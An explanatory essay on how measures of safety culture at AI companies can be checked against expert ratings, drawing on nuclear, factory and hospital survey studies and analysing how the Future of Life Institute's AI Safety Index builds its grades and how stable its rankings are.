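# Testing measures of AI lab safety culture against expert ratings and cross-lab scorecards

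## What it means to check a culture measure against expert ratings

Safety culture is the set of shared assumptions, priorities and habits that determine how an organisation treats risk when safety competes with other goals. The idea came from research on workplace accidents, and regulators of hazardous industries adopted it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines nuclear safety culture in its *Safety Culture Policy Statement* as the values and behaviours that result from a collective commitment "to emphasize safety over competing goals". Scholars still disagree on the wording, but *“Business as usual”?*, a study of technology development for the bioeconomy, finds that most definitions cover at least what a group believes and does about safety. The study applies the term to the researchers, engineers and managers who develop new technology.

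Interest has since reached the companies that build the most capable AI systems. The European Union's AI Act places duties on them, and a voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of that code, asks companies to promote a healthy risk culture. Its example indicators include anonymous surveys showing that staff are comfortable raising concerns and know the channels for doing so. A culture instrument is any structured way of measuring safety culture, such as one of these surveys, an interview protocol or a set of behavioural indicators.

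Suppose a researcher surveys several AI companies and scores one at 81 out of 100 and another at 49. The gap might reflect how the two companies treat risk, but it might also reflect a recent pay rise or staff doubts that the survey was anonymous. To find out, the researcher needs a criterion, which is an outside standard to check the scores against. SIOP's *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), a teaching text from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, warns that conclusions based on a faulty criterion have little value and may mislead the people who rely on them.

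Accidents would be the natural criterion for testing a culture measure, and in some industries they can be used. Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Leading and lagging*, studied how employees' perceptions of safety policies and practices in the chemical process industry relate to incidents over a year. Nobody can do the same for AI catastrophes, because none has happened. Nor should researchers wait for them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, point out that older industries learned from repeated accidents, while some AI harms could be irreversible or global. Smaller incidents do occur, but counting them is a poor test of culture. A company with more users will have more incidents, and a company whose staff report every near miss will look worse than one whose staff keep quiet, which is close to the opposite of what a culture measure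 should show. The fullest record may also be unavailable to researchers, since companies that sign the European code send their serious-incident reports to regulators under confidentiality rules.

Expert judgement is one substitute. It can come from a published scorecard (a cross-company rating of safety practices) or from ratings that the researcher collects. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for example, a panel of independent experts grades nine AI companies. Psychologists have long checked tests against people's opinions. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) lists supervisor ratings among the usual criteria for employment tests, along with training grades. But an expert's rating is an opinion about the company rather than an outcome. Simply Psychology's *Criterion Validity* notes that a test that agrees with a criterion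 measured at the same time will not necessarily predict anything later.

### An invented example

In an imaginary example, one team surveys staff at five companies about safety and adds some questions about pay. A second team interviews engineers. A panel of outside experts rates each company's safety culture from 0 to 4.

| Company | Staff survey (0–100) | Interviews (0–10) | Expert panel (0–4) | Satisfaction with pay (0–100) |
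|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 81 | 8 | 3.1 | 62 |
| Birch | 74 | 9 | 2.2 | 70 |
| Cedar | 66 | 6 | 2.6 | 81 |
| Dogwood | 58 | 5 | 1.4 | 55 |
| Elm | 49 | 3 | 1.0 | 74 |

*Criterion validity* is how closely the instrument's scores track the criterion. Here the survey's ranking of the companies matches the panel's, except that Birch and Cedar are swapped.

*Convergent validity* is agreement between different methods that measure the same trait. The survey and the interviews nearly match, and neither is the standard for the other. Agreement with expert ratings can be evidence of either criterion or convergent validity, depending on what the experts know. Their ratings can reasonably serve as a standard if they know things about the companies that the survey cannot detect. If they only have another partial view, a match is just convergent evidence.

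*Discriminant validity* is evidence that measures of different traits give different results when they should. Cedar ranks first and Elm second on satisfaction with pay, an order unlike the survey's. If the two columns had matched, that would have suggested that the safety questions were measuring general contentment.

*Inter-rater reliability* is the extent to which raters who see the same evidence give the same scores, beyond the agreement expected by chance. The panel column holds averages, so Cedar's 2.6 could come from three experts who all gave 2.6 or from three who gave 3.6, 2.6 and 1.6. In the second case, a different choice of experts could easily put Birch ahead. Chance alone can also produce a lot of agreement. For example, two raters who each fail 80% of companies at random will agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Raters who agree more often than chance would predict can still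 be wrong, because they may all have let one overall impression of a company influence every judgement about it, which psychologists call a halo effect.

*Criterion contamination* occurs when the criterion is influenced by something other than what it should reflect. SIOP gives the example of a supervisor who rates an employee's decision-making after learning that the employee came top in a reasoning test. The rating may then reflect the test score as much as the employee's ability. Similarly, if Alder publishes its survey score of 81 in a blog post and the panel reads the post before grading, part of the match between survey and panel comes from the published score's influence on the panel. Even if the panel never sees the score, staff and experts who have all read the same news stories about Elm can give matching answers for that reason alone, a problem called circularity.

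The opposite fault is *criterion deficiency*, in which the criterion leaves out something that belongs in it. A panel that saw only the companies' published policies would have a deficient basis for rating culture, even if it read them carefully.

### Spearman's rho

"Nearly the same order" needs a number. The usual choice is Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ or rho. Rank the companies on each measure, take the difference *d* between each company's two ranks, and compute

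ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where *n* is the number of companies and Σd² is the sum of the squared differences. Identical orders give 1, exactly reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give values around 0.

For the survey and the panel, the differences are 0, −1, 1, 0 and 0. Their squares add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. ρ is also 0.9 for the survey and the interviews. For the survey and satisfaction with pay, the squares add up to 24, so ρ is −0.2.

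Ranks suit expert grades because nobody knows whether the step from D to C is as large as the step from C to B. SIOP lists such unequal units among the standard sources of bias in a criterion. However, rho does not reflect the size of the gaps between ratings, and its short formula assumes that there are no ties. Tied companies each get the average of the ranks they occupy, and the analyst then computes an ordinary correlation on the ranks. Letter grades often produce ties. For example, three of the nine companies in the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index have an overall F, though their numerical scores differ.

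With so few companies, a high correlation could plausibly arise by chance. Five companies can be ranked in 120 orders, and five of those orders correlate with a given ranking at 0.9 or better, so a survey with no validity would reach a rho that high about 4% of the time. With nine companies, a rho of about 0.6 is equally unlikely by chance. But this calculation does not rule out a contaminated panel, which does not produce a random order and would be expected to yield a high rho.

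### Ranking, change and level

A researcher who reports that a culture instrument "agrees with the experts" could mean that it ranks companies correctly, that it detects change within one company, or that its absolute scores are meaningful. These claims need different evidence, and evidence for one gives little support to the others.

To show that an instrument can *rank* companies, we need a set of companies that it and independent raters have scored over the same period, and a rho too high for luck. Even then, the agreement may only reflect the gap between the leading companies and the rest. In the Summer 2026 edition of the index, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind score between 2.01 and 2.66, and the other six companies score at most 1.32. An instrument that put those three on top but ordered companies at random within each group would still have an average rho of about 0.68 against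 the index. That is too high for luck with nine companies, but anyone who follows the news could have named the top three. A more demanding test would check whether the instrument orders companies correctly within each group.

A claim about *change* needs repeated measurement, with the same staff questions and grading method each time. The analyst then compares changes in scores rather than rankings. The winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) covers eight of the nine companies in the summer edition. The two rankings correlate at 0.79 and have the same top three, but xAI fell from 1.17 to 0.65 and DeepSeek from 1.02 to 0.47, while Meta rose from 1.10 to 1.32. A culture measure could match the ranking well in both editions and still miss all three changes.

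It is also unclear how much of this movement reflects changes at the companies. Between editions, the Future of Life Institute added two indicators and a panel member, and xAI, which had answered the institute's company survey for every earlier edition, did not answer. OpenAI's grade dropped from C+ to C on a score difference of 0.03 points. The best evidence for a claim about change would probably come from a dated event inside one company, such as the removal of a safety team's veto. The researcher would predict beforehand which survey answers should change, and would compare the company with others that had no such event.

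*Level* is the hardest to check. To say that 81 is good, or that anything under 60 is dangerous, someone must link scores to consequences. Studies of incidents in chemical plants can attempt this, but expert ratings of AI companies cannot, because their own levels aren't tied to consequences either. Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored companies' written safety frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave Anthropic 34%, the highest of twelve scores. Anthropic also ranks first in the AI Safety Index, with a C+, but 34% looks like a fail and C+ like a pass. Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational and say they are assuming that higher scores would mean more safety. Agreement with such ratings can show that experts find a company's practice inadequate, but not that a given score separates safe from unsafe.

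### Culture and its stand-ins

All of this assumes that the experts were rating culture. Often they were rating something easier to see.

*A Multilevel Model of Safety Climate* (Zohar and Luria, 2005) explains why written policy, a common stand-in for safety culture, can mislead. The paper studies safety climate, which is employees' shared perception of safety's priority at work and roughly what a staff survey captures. Workers infer that priority from patterns of behaviour. If a supervisor tells them to skip certain safety procedures whenever production falls behind schedule, they learn that speed comes first, whatever the manual says. Zohar and Luria also found that climate varied between groups in a single organisation, so one rating per company may average over differences between teams.

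xAI and Meta both show this gap between what a company says and what it does. xAI committed in its safety framework to share evaluation results, but Stelling and colleagues record that it released its Grok 4 model without the document that would have contained them. The Future of Life Institute judged the quality of Meta's whistleblowing policy to be reasonable, but found that Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. The organisational psychologist Edgar Schein, quoted in nuclearsafety.info's *Nuclear Safety Culture*, advises investigators to start by finding conflicts between stated values and visible behaviour, and then ask what drives the behaviour.

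*Transparency* is another stand-in, because a company that publishes a lot gives raters more to reward. Stelling and colleagues concede that a company with strong internal practices and thin documentation might score below one with weaker practices and clearer documents. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that most outside assessments of AI companies rely on public information, and argues that meaningful assurance needs access to non-public material, including governance records and staff interviews.

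There is also *model behaviour*, such as how often a company's AI refuses dangerous requests or how it does on safety benchmarks. This describes the product, and a few careful engineers could produce a well-behaved model at a company with poor habits. The reverse can happen too. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) draws on research into organisations that sustained strong safety performance with unreliable components because their people actively managed the known weaknesses. It describes culture as a condition that affects which safety actions are available and legitimate, not as a mechanism that performs them. The grades in the AI Safety Index fit the distinction between model behaviour and culture. In the Summer 2026 edition, the Chinese developer Z.ai scores higher than Meta on current harms (C- against D-), a domain that relies heavily on benchmarks, but lower on governance and accountability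 (F against D+).

In the limitations section of its Summer 2026 report, the Future of Life Institute warns that its index "may undervalue crucial but hard-to-measure factors such as safety culture" because it concentrates on what outsiders can see and document. It adds that companies control what they disclose, which makes poor transparency hard to tell from poor practice. Two of the 37 indicators do touch on culture. One concerns whether staff feel able to report safety concerns, and the other, on risk governance, includes a "safety-oriented culture" among several things to look for. In SIOP's terms, the institute is describing its index as a deficient criterion. So if a staff survey and the index disagree about a company, the survey may be wrong, or it may have picked up something the panel could not see, and rho would be equally low in either case.

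## What inspectors' and regulators' ratings have shown about culture surveys in other industries

Panels that grade AI companies work mostly from documents. In factories, nuclear plants and hospitals, researchers have compared staff surveys with the judgements of people who inspect sites in person. These comparisons give some idea of how closely a sound culture survey should agree with well-informed raters. The hospital comparisons also show how a rating can come to be based partly on the same kind of evidence it is supposed to check.

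### Factory inspectors

In 1980 the psychologist Dov Zohar tested a 40-item questionnaire on safety climate at 20 factories in Israel. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia's *Organizational Climate and Safety* (2011), he sampled 20 production workers in each factory. Safety inspectors ranked the factories on their safety practices and accident-prevention programmes, and Zohar used Spearman's rho to compare their ranking with the ranking by climate score. Factories with better climate scores tended to rank higher with the inspectors.

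The inspectors ranked each factory only against others in the same type of production. A foundry is more dangerous than a bakery whatever its managers think about safety, so a single ranking of all 20 plants could have favored bakeries simply because their work is less dangerous. But each separate ranking contains few plants. Even if there were only four types of production, the average ranking would have only five plants, so even a high rho could be due to chance. The pattern across industries is therefore better evidence than any one coefficient.

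The workers and the inspectors were also judging some of the same things. Zohar's questions covered the importance of safety training and the status of the plant's safety officer and safety committee. An active committee would probably impress an inspector rating the accident-prevention programme, and it would also raise the workers' scores. Agreement of that kind shows that both groups noticed the committee, but it is weaker evidence about whether supervisors let people skip procedures when production falls behind.

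Later researchers mostly reused Zohar's questionnaire without the inspectors' ratings, and they found different numbers of dimensions in it. Zohar had found eight dimensions of climate, but the ILO Encyclopaedia reports that Brown and Holmes found three at ten American companies, and that Dedobbeleer and Béland, using a shorter set of questions, found two at nine construction sites. However, Dedobbeleer and Béland also found that climate scores were positively related to objective characteristics of the sites, and a Finnish team obtained similar results at 16 construction sites.

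*Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship* (Cooper and Phillips, 2004) lists only three studies that used expert ratings as a criterion: Zohar's, one by Arboleda and colleagues, and Diaz and Cabrera's *Safety climate and attitude as evaluation measures of organizational safety* (1997), which looked at airport ground-handling companies. Most of the other studies it reviewed had not compared climate scores with any measure of safety performance, relying instead on differences between groups of staff, such as older and younger workers. Such differences show that a questionnaire can separate people, but not that it measures safety.

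Cooper and Phillips also surveyed a packaging plant with 540 staff twice, a year apart, while trained employees recorded how often their colleagues worked safely. Answers about the importance of safety training predicted safe behaviour. But changes in climate scores did not reliably match changes in behaviour (the correlation of 0.56 was not statistically significant). The response rate fell from 69% to 35% between the surveys, so some of the apparent change could have come from different people answering.

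### American nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators promoted safety culture for years before anyone had good evidence that it was linked to plant performance. In a 2002 review for an NRC advisory committee, Sorensen concluded that the international guidance on safety culture had assumed the link.

The most thorough test came from Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*. Two of them worked for the NRC and the third for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own body. In the summer of 2010, INPO sent its survey to about 100 randomly chosen people at each site and received usable answers from 2,876 people at 63 sites, or 97% of the operating plants in the United States. Morrow and colleagues correlated each site's average score with eleven measures of performance for 2010, and again for 2011.

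Some of these measures are the regulator's judgements. When NRC inspectors find a fault, they can tag it with a broader cause, called a cross-cutting aspect, such as poor control of work. If four or more findings share a tag within twelve months and the NRC doubts the plant's response, it declares a substantive cross-cutting issue. The NRC also assigns every plant one of five levels of oversight. Other measures count events, such as unplanned scrams (immediate reactor shutdowns).

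The table gives the correlations with the overall survey score. Negative values mean that plants with better scores had fewer problems, and an asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5% level.

| Measure | Basis | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All findings tagged with a cross-cutting aspect | Inspectors' judgement | −0.39* | −0.20 |
| Tagged findings on human performance | Inspectors' judgement | −0.28* | −0.12 |
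| Tagged findings on identifying and fixing problems | Inspectors' judgement | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Substantive cross-cutting issues | NRC judgement | −0.23 | −0.26* |
| Level of NRC oversight | Findings and indicators | −0.23 | −0.30* |
| Allegations made to the NRC | Reports by plant personnel | −0.21 | −0.36* |
| Unplanned scrams | Event rate | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | Measurement | −0.27* | −0.45* |
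| Events caused by human error | Event rate | −0.36* | −0.22 |
| Production lost to unplanned events | Measurement | −0.11 | −0.31* |
| Industrial accidents | Event rate | 0.01 | −0.25 |

Thirteen of the 22 correlations are significant, where chance alone would produce about one. The thirteen are not all independent, because two of the rows are subsets of the first, but the overall pattern is still hard to attribute to chance. The correlations are modest, and even the strongest, −0.45, leaves about 80% of the variation between plants unexplained.

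The inspectors' judgements did not track the survey noticeably better than the event counts did. In 2010, survey scores correlated at −0.39 with tagged findings and −0.37 with scrams. In 2011, the correlation with tagged findings was roughly half as strong, while the correlation with the level of oversight was somewhat stronger. Morrow and colleagues suggest that a low score may reflect problems that are only starting to accumulate, and that the regulator steps in later.

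I would put more weight on the 2011 column.

The survey ran from June to August 2010, but the 2010 measures cover the whole year, so half of the events had already happened when staff answered. People who had just been through a bad inspection or a scram might well have rated their plant lower because of it. That can't explain a correlation with the following year's events, although plants with long-running problems would do badly in both years.

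The survey was not fully independent of the inspections either. Morrow and colleagues drew some of its questions from the NRC's inspection programme, so staff and inspectors were partly applying the same idea of good practice.

Industrial accidents were the only measure with no significant link to the overall score in either year. The rate of workplace injuries may have little to do with how carefully a plant runs its reactor.

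Some questions also worked much better than others. Sites where staff saw more of a "questioning attitude" had fewer allegations in both years (−0.41 and −0.48). Answers to questions about personal responsibility, such as whether it is the respondent's job to raise concerns, were unrelated to most measures. Nearly everyone agreed with these questions, with an average score of 6.54 out of 7. A survey of AI companies would probably have the same problem if it asked staff about their own commitment to safety.

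Morrow and colleagues also entered all nine groups of questions into a single statistical model, which explained 23–52% of the variation in nine of the 2010 measures. Those figures overstate the fit, because nine predictors will match data from 63 sites partly by chance. The standard adjustment for this lowers the range to 10–43%.

Research in other industries has produced correlations of similar size. The meta-analyses that Morrow and colleagues cite found correlations of −0.22 to −0.39 between safety culture and accidents or injuries, and stronger correlations, of 0.43 to 0.61, between safety culture and safety behaviour that employees reported themselves. Behaviour is closer to culture than accidents are, which may explain part of the gap. But the same employees also supplied both measures, which Cooper and Phillips warn tends to inflate correlations.

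### English hospitals

In England, the Care Quality Commission (CQC) inspects the trusts that run National Health Service hospitals and rates them from "inadequate" to "outstanding". The CQC has compared its ratings with the 2016 national survey of trust staff. The health-service journal HSJ reported that 34% of staff at inadequate trusts had seen a potentially harmful error, near miss or incident in the previous month. Staff at these trusts were significantly more likely to witness harmful errors but less likely to report them, so a count of reported errors would have made these trusts look safer than they were.

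The survey and the ratings clearly agree to some extent, but some of that agreement arises because the CQC's ratings include feedback from staff and inpatients, a problem known as criterion contamination. If staff are unhappy with a trust, their views can lower its rating directly, even if inspectors find nothing else wrong.

Contamination also makes it harder to interpret claims about improvement. *Boosting staff wellbeing improves NHS trusts' CQC ratings, report finds* (Rimmer, 2019) describes a report in which NHS Providers, which represents trusts, attributed better ratings partly to work on staff engagement. Engaged staff may have given better care, but happier staff would also give inspectors better feedback, which could raise the rating even if care did not change.

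One way to avoid this problem is to compare survey answers with a measure that contains no staff opinion, such as death rates. Medical Xpress (2013) reports that Richard Pinder and colleagues at Imperial College London found that hospitals with lower mortality were more likely to have staff who were satisfied with the quality of care. Survey answers cannot change a death rate, so this is better evidence than a match with CQC ratings, though it concerns satisfaction with care rather than safety culture.

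Pinder's team unexpectedly found that the satisfaction of non-clinical staff was as closely tied to hospital performance as that of doctors. This may be because a good culture reaches everyone in a hospital, but receptionists may instead have heard how their hospital was doing and answered accordingly. The same doubt would apply to an AI company if its sales staff and its safety researchers gave equally accurate answers about safety.

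### What these raters had to work with

Inspectors can see things that a company would not publish. Sorensen's review for the NRC describes international guidelines that tell assessors to walk through a plant and look at housekeeping, the use of protective equipment and the alertness of control-room staff. Assessors also read log-books and training records, and ask whether managers support audits and act on them willingly. Raters of AI companies mostly lack this kind of access, although a few assessors are now embedded in some of the companies. Assessors also need a way to grade what they see. The guidelines contain about 300 detailed questions, but Sorensen complains that they don't explain how to turn the answers into an overall conclusion.

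The number of sites matters just as much. *Relationship between employee engagement scores and service quality ratings* covers 97 hospital trusts, and *Relationship between staff thriving, through engagement and research activity* (2021) covers 129. The AI Safety Index grades nine companies. If a culture survey's true correlation with a rating were 0.37, about as strong as the link between the nuclear survey and scrams in 2010, a researcher would need roughly 55 sites for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. With nine sites, the chance would be about one in six. A study of 13 offshore oil and gas installations, which Morrow and colleagues discuss, had this problem. Its correlations were in the expected direction but were not statistically significant.

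The nuclear results also suggest caution about very high correlations. If the ratings of inspectors with full access to 63 plants correlate with a staff survey at around 0.3 or 0.4, a correlation of 0.9 between an AI culture survey and a published scorecard would be surprising. It could be genuine, since AI companies may differ far more than plants under the same regulator, but a researcher should first rule out circularity.

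Inspectors with legal powers do not depend on a company's goodwill. The NRC can order a plant to shut down, and it investigates concerns that workers bring to it directly. *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Oversight of Safety Culture* (Morrow, Thompson and colleagues, 2014) also lists safety culture assessments among its tools. By contrast, xAI could leave the Future of Life Institute's survey unanswered. But enforcement complicates the data. Plants with poor records get extra inspections, which tend to turn up more faults, so the number of findings partly reflects how hard the inspectors looked. Press coverage may similarly give the most closely watched AI companies the longest lists of known failings.

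Finally, inspectors' judgements could be compared with a record of smaller incidents. Nuclear plants report unplanned scrams per 7,000 hours of reactor operation and accidents per 200,000 hours worked, so a large site does not look worse just because of its size. Raters of AI companies have no equivalent figures collected in the same way for every company, such as serious incidents per million hours of use. Without them, it is hard to tell whether a company that a panel grades poorly has more failures than others or its failures are just better known.

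## How the AI Safety Index is built and what its grades can support

The AI Safety Index's reviewers grade each company from a file of evidence rather than on-site inspections. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that also campaigns on AI policy, compiles the file, picks the reviewers and publishes their averaged grades. It wants the results to create "reputational pressure" for higher standards. The Summer 2026 edition is the fourth, and the institute still presented it as current in early December 2026.

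### From evidence to grades

The institute chose nine companies for this edition, mainly by their models' rankings on Arena, a public leaderboard, on 11 April 2026. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no top-ten model at the time, but the institute kept it for one more edition because the company was still investing in very advanced AI.

Staff then collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains:

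- Risk assessment (6 indicators): whether companies test their models for dangerous capabilities, and whether outsiders check the tests.
- Current harms (9): benchmark results, privacy, safety incidents and military use.
- Safety frameworks (4): companies' written plans for managing severe risks.
- Existential safety (4): preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
- Governance and accountability (4): legal structure and whistleblowing.
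- Information sharing (10): openness about models and risks, and positions on regulation.

Most of the evidence is public, including model documentation, company policies, interviews with executives, press reports and some assessments by other groups. To fill gaps, the Future of Life Institute emailed the companies a 35-question survey on 20 April 2026, with 16 questions on whistleblowing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered, although Z.ai skipped the whistleblowing questions. The survey was of companies rather than their staff, so the answers are official accounts of policy. The institute cannot verify them and assumes they are true.

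Evidence collection closed on 3 June 2026, and seven reviewers received the grading sheets the same day. Each reviewer graded only the domains that matched their expertise. They gave every company one letter grade per domain and could add comments. The indicators within a domain have no fixed weights, so one reviewer can grade governance mostly on legal structure while another grades it mostly on how a company treats critics.

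The institute converts the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F. A company's domain score is the average of its reviewers' grades, and its overall score is the average of the six domain scores:

S = (1/6) Σ (average grade in domain *d*), for *d* = 1 to 6

For example, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic domain scores of 2.5, 2.8, 2.15, 1.0, 3.7 and 3.7 in the Summer 2025 edition. Their average is 2.64, which matches the published overall score.

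The last step converts the overall score back into a letter. The published results fit a rule that gives each company the highest letter whose value its score reaches. Anthropic's 2.66 is a C+ because a B- starts at 2.7, and xAI's 0.65 is an F because a D- starts at 0.7. If three reviewers grade a domain and one of them raises a company's grade there by a full letter, its overall score goes up by 1/18, or about 0.06. That would have been enough to give Anthropic a B- or xAI a D-.

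These are the Summer 2026 results, along with each company's grade in the domain closest to culture:

| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Governance and accountability | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C- | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | In part |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | No |
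| xAI | 0.65 | F | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | No |

The numbers of companies, indicators and reviewers have changed with each edition of the index. The Future of Life Institute's first edition, in December 2024, covered six companies and used 42 indicators and seven volunteer reviewers, whom the institute recruited mainly from academia. The Summer 2025 edition covered seven companies with 33 indicators and six reviewers, and only three companies answered its survey. The Winter 2025 edition covered eight companies with 35 indicators and eight reviewers, and five companies answered the survey.

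Anthropic's overall score barely changed across the last three editions (2.64, 2.67 and 2.66), but its governance grade went from A- to B- to B. A steady overall score can therefore hide changes in governance, the domain a culture researcher cares about most.

### Where culture appears

The indicator closest to safety culture is "Reporting Culture and Whistleblowing Track Record". It covers whether staff can raise safety concerns without fear of retaliation and trust the company to address them. The other three indicators in the governance domain cover the company's legal structure, how much of its whistleblowing policy is public, and how good that policy is.

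Reviewers don't grade reporting culture separately, because the form asks them for one grade per company for the whole domain. If a reviewer weighted the domain's four indicators equally, reporting culture would make up a quarter of the domain grade and 1/24 of the overall score. A company that went from an F to an A on reporting culture alone would gain about 0.17 points overall. In the Summer 2026 table, that gain would move Alibaba Cloud above Z.ai, or Mistral above DeepSeek, but would not move any other company up a place.

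The domain's grading scale also barely addresses culture. An A requires clear and enforceable accountability with strong whistleblowing, legal and oversight systems, while an F means there is no credible framework. None of the five grade descriptions covers whether employees feel able to speak up.

The guidance for the indicator itself is closer to what a culture researcher would want. It sets out six kinds of evidence:

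- past whistleblowing cases
- non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements
- how leaders respond to dissent
- third-party evidence of psychological safety
- leaks of safety information
- departures linked to safety governance

The AI Safety Index's description of best practice includes at least one anonymised survey in which 70% or more of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. But the Future of Life Institute lists no such survey for any of the nine companies.

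If a researcher published a survey of lab safety culture, the institute could reasonably add it to the next grading sheet, and the grades would then no longer be an independent check on the survey. The researcher should therefore compare the survey only with an edition of the index whose evidence collection ended before the survey results came out.

### What the grading sheet lists

Without staff surveys, the sheet relies mostly on public disputes. Anthropic's favourable entry records that the company gave up non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements in July 2024, that no whistleblower or retaliation incident has become public since the Summer 2025 edition, and that Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a California AI law that protects whistleblowers.

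OpenAI's entry covers safety-driven resignations, disputes over non-disparagement and equity-clawback clauses, and the 2024 "Right to Warn" campaign for stronger whistleblower rights. It also covers OpenAI's January 2026 firing of an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT. OpenAI cited sexual discrimination as the reason. The main item in Meta's entry is an arbitration ruling that bars a former director from promoting her memoir, with a $50,000 penalty for each breach.

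Some of the evidence has little to do with AI safety. The Google DeepMind entry includes a former Google Cloud director's complaint about a supervisor's behaviour, and a Google sales employee's claim that the company retaliated against her for reporting a manager's conduct, which a judge dismissed. An AI engineer's claim that Google unfairly dismissed him for protesting against military work is more relevant, but Google disputes his account. Alibaba Cloud's only case dates from 2021, when Alibaba fired an employee who had accused her manager and a client of sexual assault. Such cases may be some evidence of how a company treats people who complain, but they are weak evidence of whether a researcher could delay a model launch by raising a technical concern.

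For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, the institute found no public record of whistleblowing, retaliation, disputes over non-disclosure agreements or leaks. Reviewers disagreed about how to interpret this, with some seeing little to evaluate and others noting that there were also no reported incidents. All three companies have an F for governance, but they also lack a published whistleblowing policy, so the grade does not show how much the empty record counted against them.

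Whistleblowing policy quality is the only part of the domain with detailed scores. The institute rated each company on 29 items from 0 to 10, giving zero wherever it found no information. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7, and no other company scored above 1.0. Despite the similar whistleblowing scores, Google DeepMind got a C- for governance and Anthropic got a B. Google's record with employees might explain the gap, as might Anthropic's legal structure, which includes an independent trust with the power to appoint directors, but readers can't separate these explanations using a single domain grade.

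Reviewers' views about culture can also affect grades outside the governance domain. In Summer 2025, the Future of Life Institute reported that OpenAI's "deteriorating safety culture" had led to its F in existential safety. The reviewers pointed to high turnover in the company's safety team. So a researcher cannot isolate culture by using the governance grade, or remove its influence by leaving that grade out.

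### How stable the ranking is

A useful criterion should give similar results when little has changed. The Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 rankings have a correlation of 0.79, but much of it depends on the top three companies, as the table shows. The table leaves out Mistral, which was new to the index in 2026, and *d* is the winter rank minus the summer rank.

| Company | Winter 2025 score | Winter rank | Summer 2026 score | Summer rank | *d* | *d*² |
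|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 1 | 2.66 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2 | 2.28 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 3 | 2.01 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 4 | 0.65 | 7 | −3 | 9 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 5 | 0.88 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 6 | 1.32 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 7 | 0.47 | 8 | −1 | 1 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 8 | 0.87 | 6 | 2 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 18. For all eight companies,

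ρ = 1 − (6 × 18) / (8 × 63) = 1 − 108/504 ≈ 0.79

The top three kept their places, so the lower five account for all 18. For those five alone,

ρ = 1 − (6 × 18) / (5 × 24) = 1 − 108/120 = 0.10

The winter order of the lower five barely predicted their summer order. If the top three kept their places and the other five were ordered randomly, ρ would still average 0.76.

The five lowest-scoring companies were close together in winter, with 0.19 points between xAI in fourth place and Alibaba Cloud in eighth. Meta, in sixth, was 0.07 points behind xAI. Press coverage can make changes in rank among these companies look more meaningful than they are. For instance, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh, but did not give the scores.

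The rankings appear more stable in an earlier comparison, between the Summer 2025 and Winter 2025 editions. Seven companies appear in both, and the only change in their order is that Meta and Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI) swapped places. That gives a ρ of 0.96 for all seven and 0.8 for the lower four. But four of the 24 possible orders of four companies would give 0.8 or better, so a random order would match this well about 17% of the time.

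The scores moved more than the ranks. DeepSeek's score rose from 0.37 to 1.02 and then fell to 0.47 in about a year. Its practices may have improved and then worsened, but the reviewers may also have changed how they treat missing evidence. Two reviewers joined for the Winter 2025 edition, when the institute also began briefing the panel on Chinese regulation. Two others left and one joined before the Summer 2026 edition.

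Disclosure could also explain some of the score changes. Between Winter 2025 and Summer 2026, Meta was the only company to start answering the survey and the only one whose score rose. xAI was the only company to stop answering, and its score fell by 0.52. Answering the survey is an indicator in the information-sharing domain, and the answers are also used as evidence for other indicators. Disclosure cannot explain all of the changes, because DeepSeek answered neither survey and its score fell by 0.55.

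### What the individual grades would add

To tell real change from noise, we would need to know how much reviewers disagree about the same company. Suppose three reviewers grade each of the six domains, their grades within a domain have a standard deviation of *s*, and their errors are independent. An overall score then averages 18 grades, so its standard error is *s*/√18. The standard error of the difference between two editions is √2 times as large, or *s*/3.

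If *s* is 0.7, or roughly two steps on the letter scale, the standard error of a change is about 0.23. Meta's rise of 0.22 could then easily be noise, while xAI's fall of 0.52 would be a little over twice the standard error and probably real. If *s* is 0.3, the standard error is 0.1 and both changes would stand out from the noise. But errors may not be independent. A reviewer who distrusts a company may mark it down in every domain, which would make the overall score noisier, while a reviewer who is equally harsh in both editions would add less noise to the change in score.

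Nobody outside the project can estimate *s* or inter-rater reliability, because the Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential. Estimating reliability requires comparing the variation between companies with the variation between reviewers of the same company, and the published averages contain only the variation between companies.

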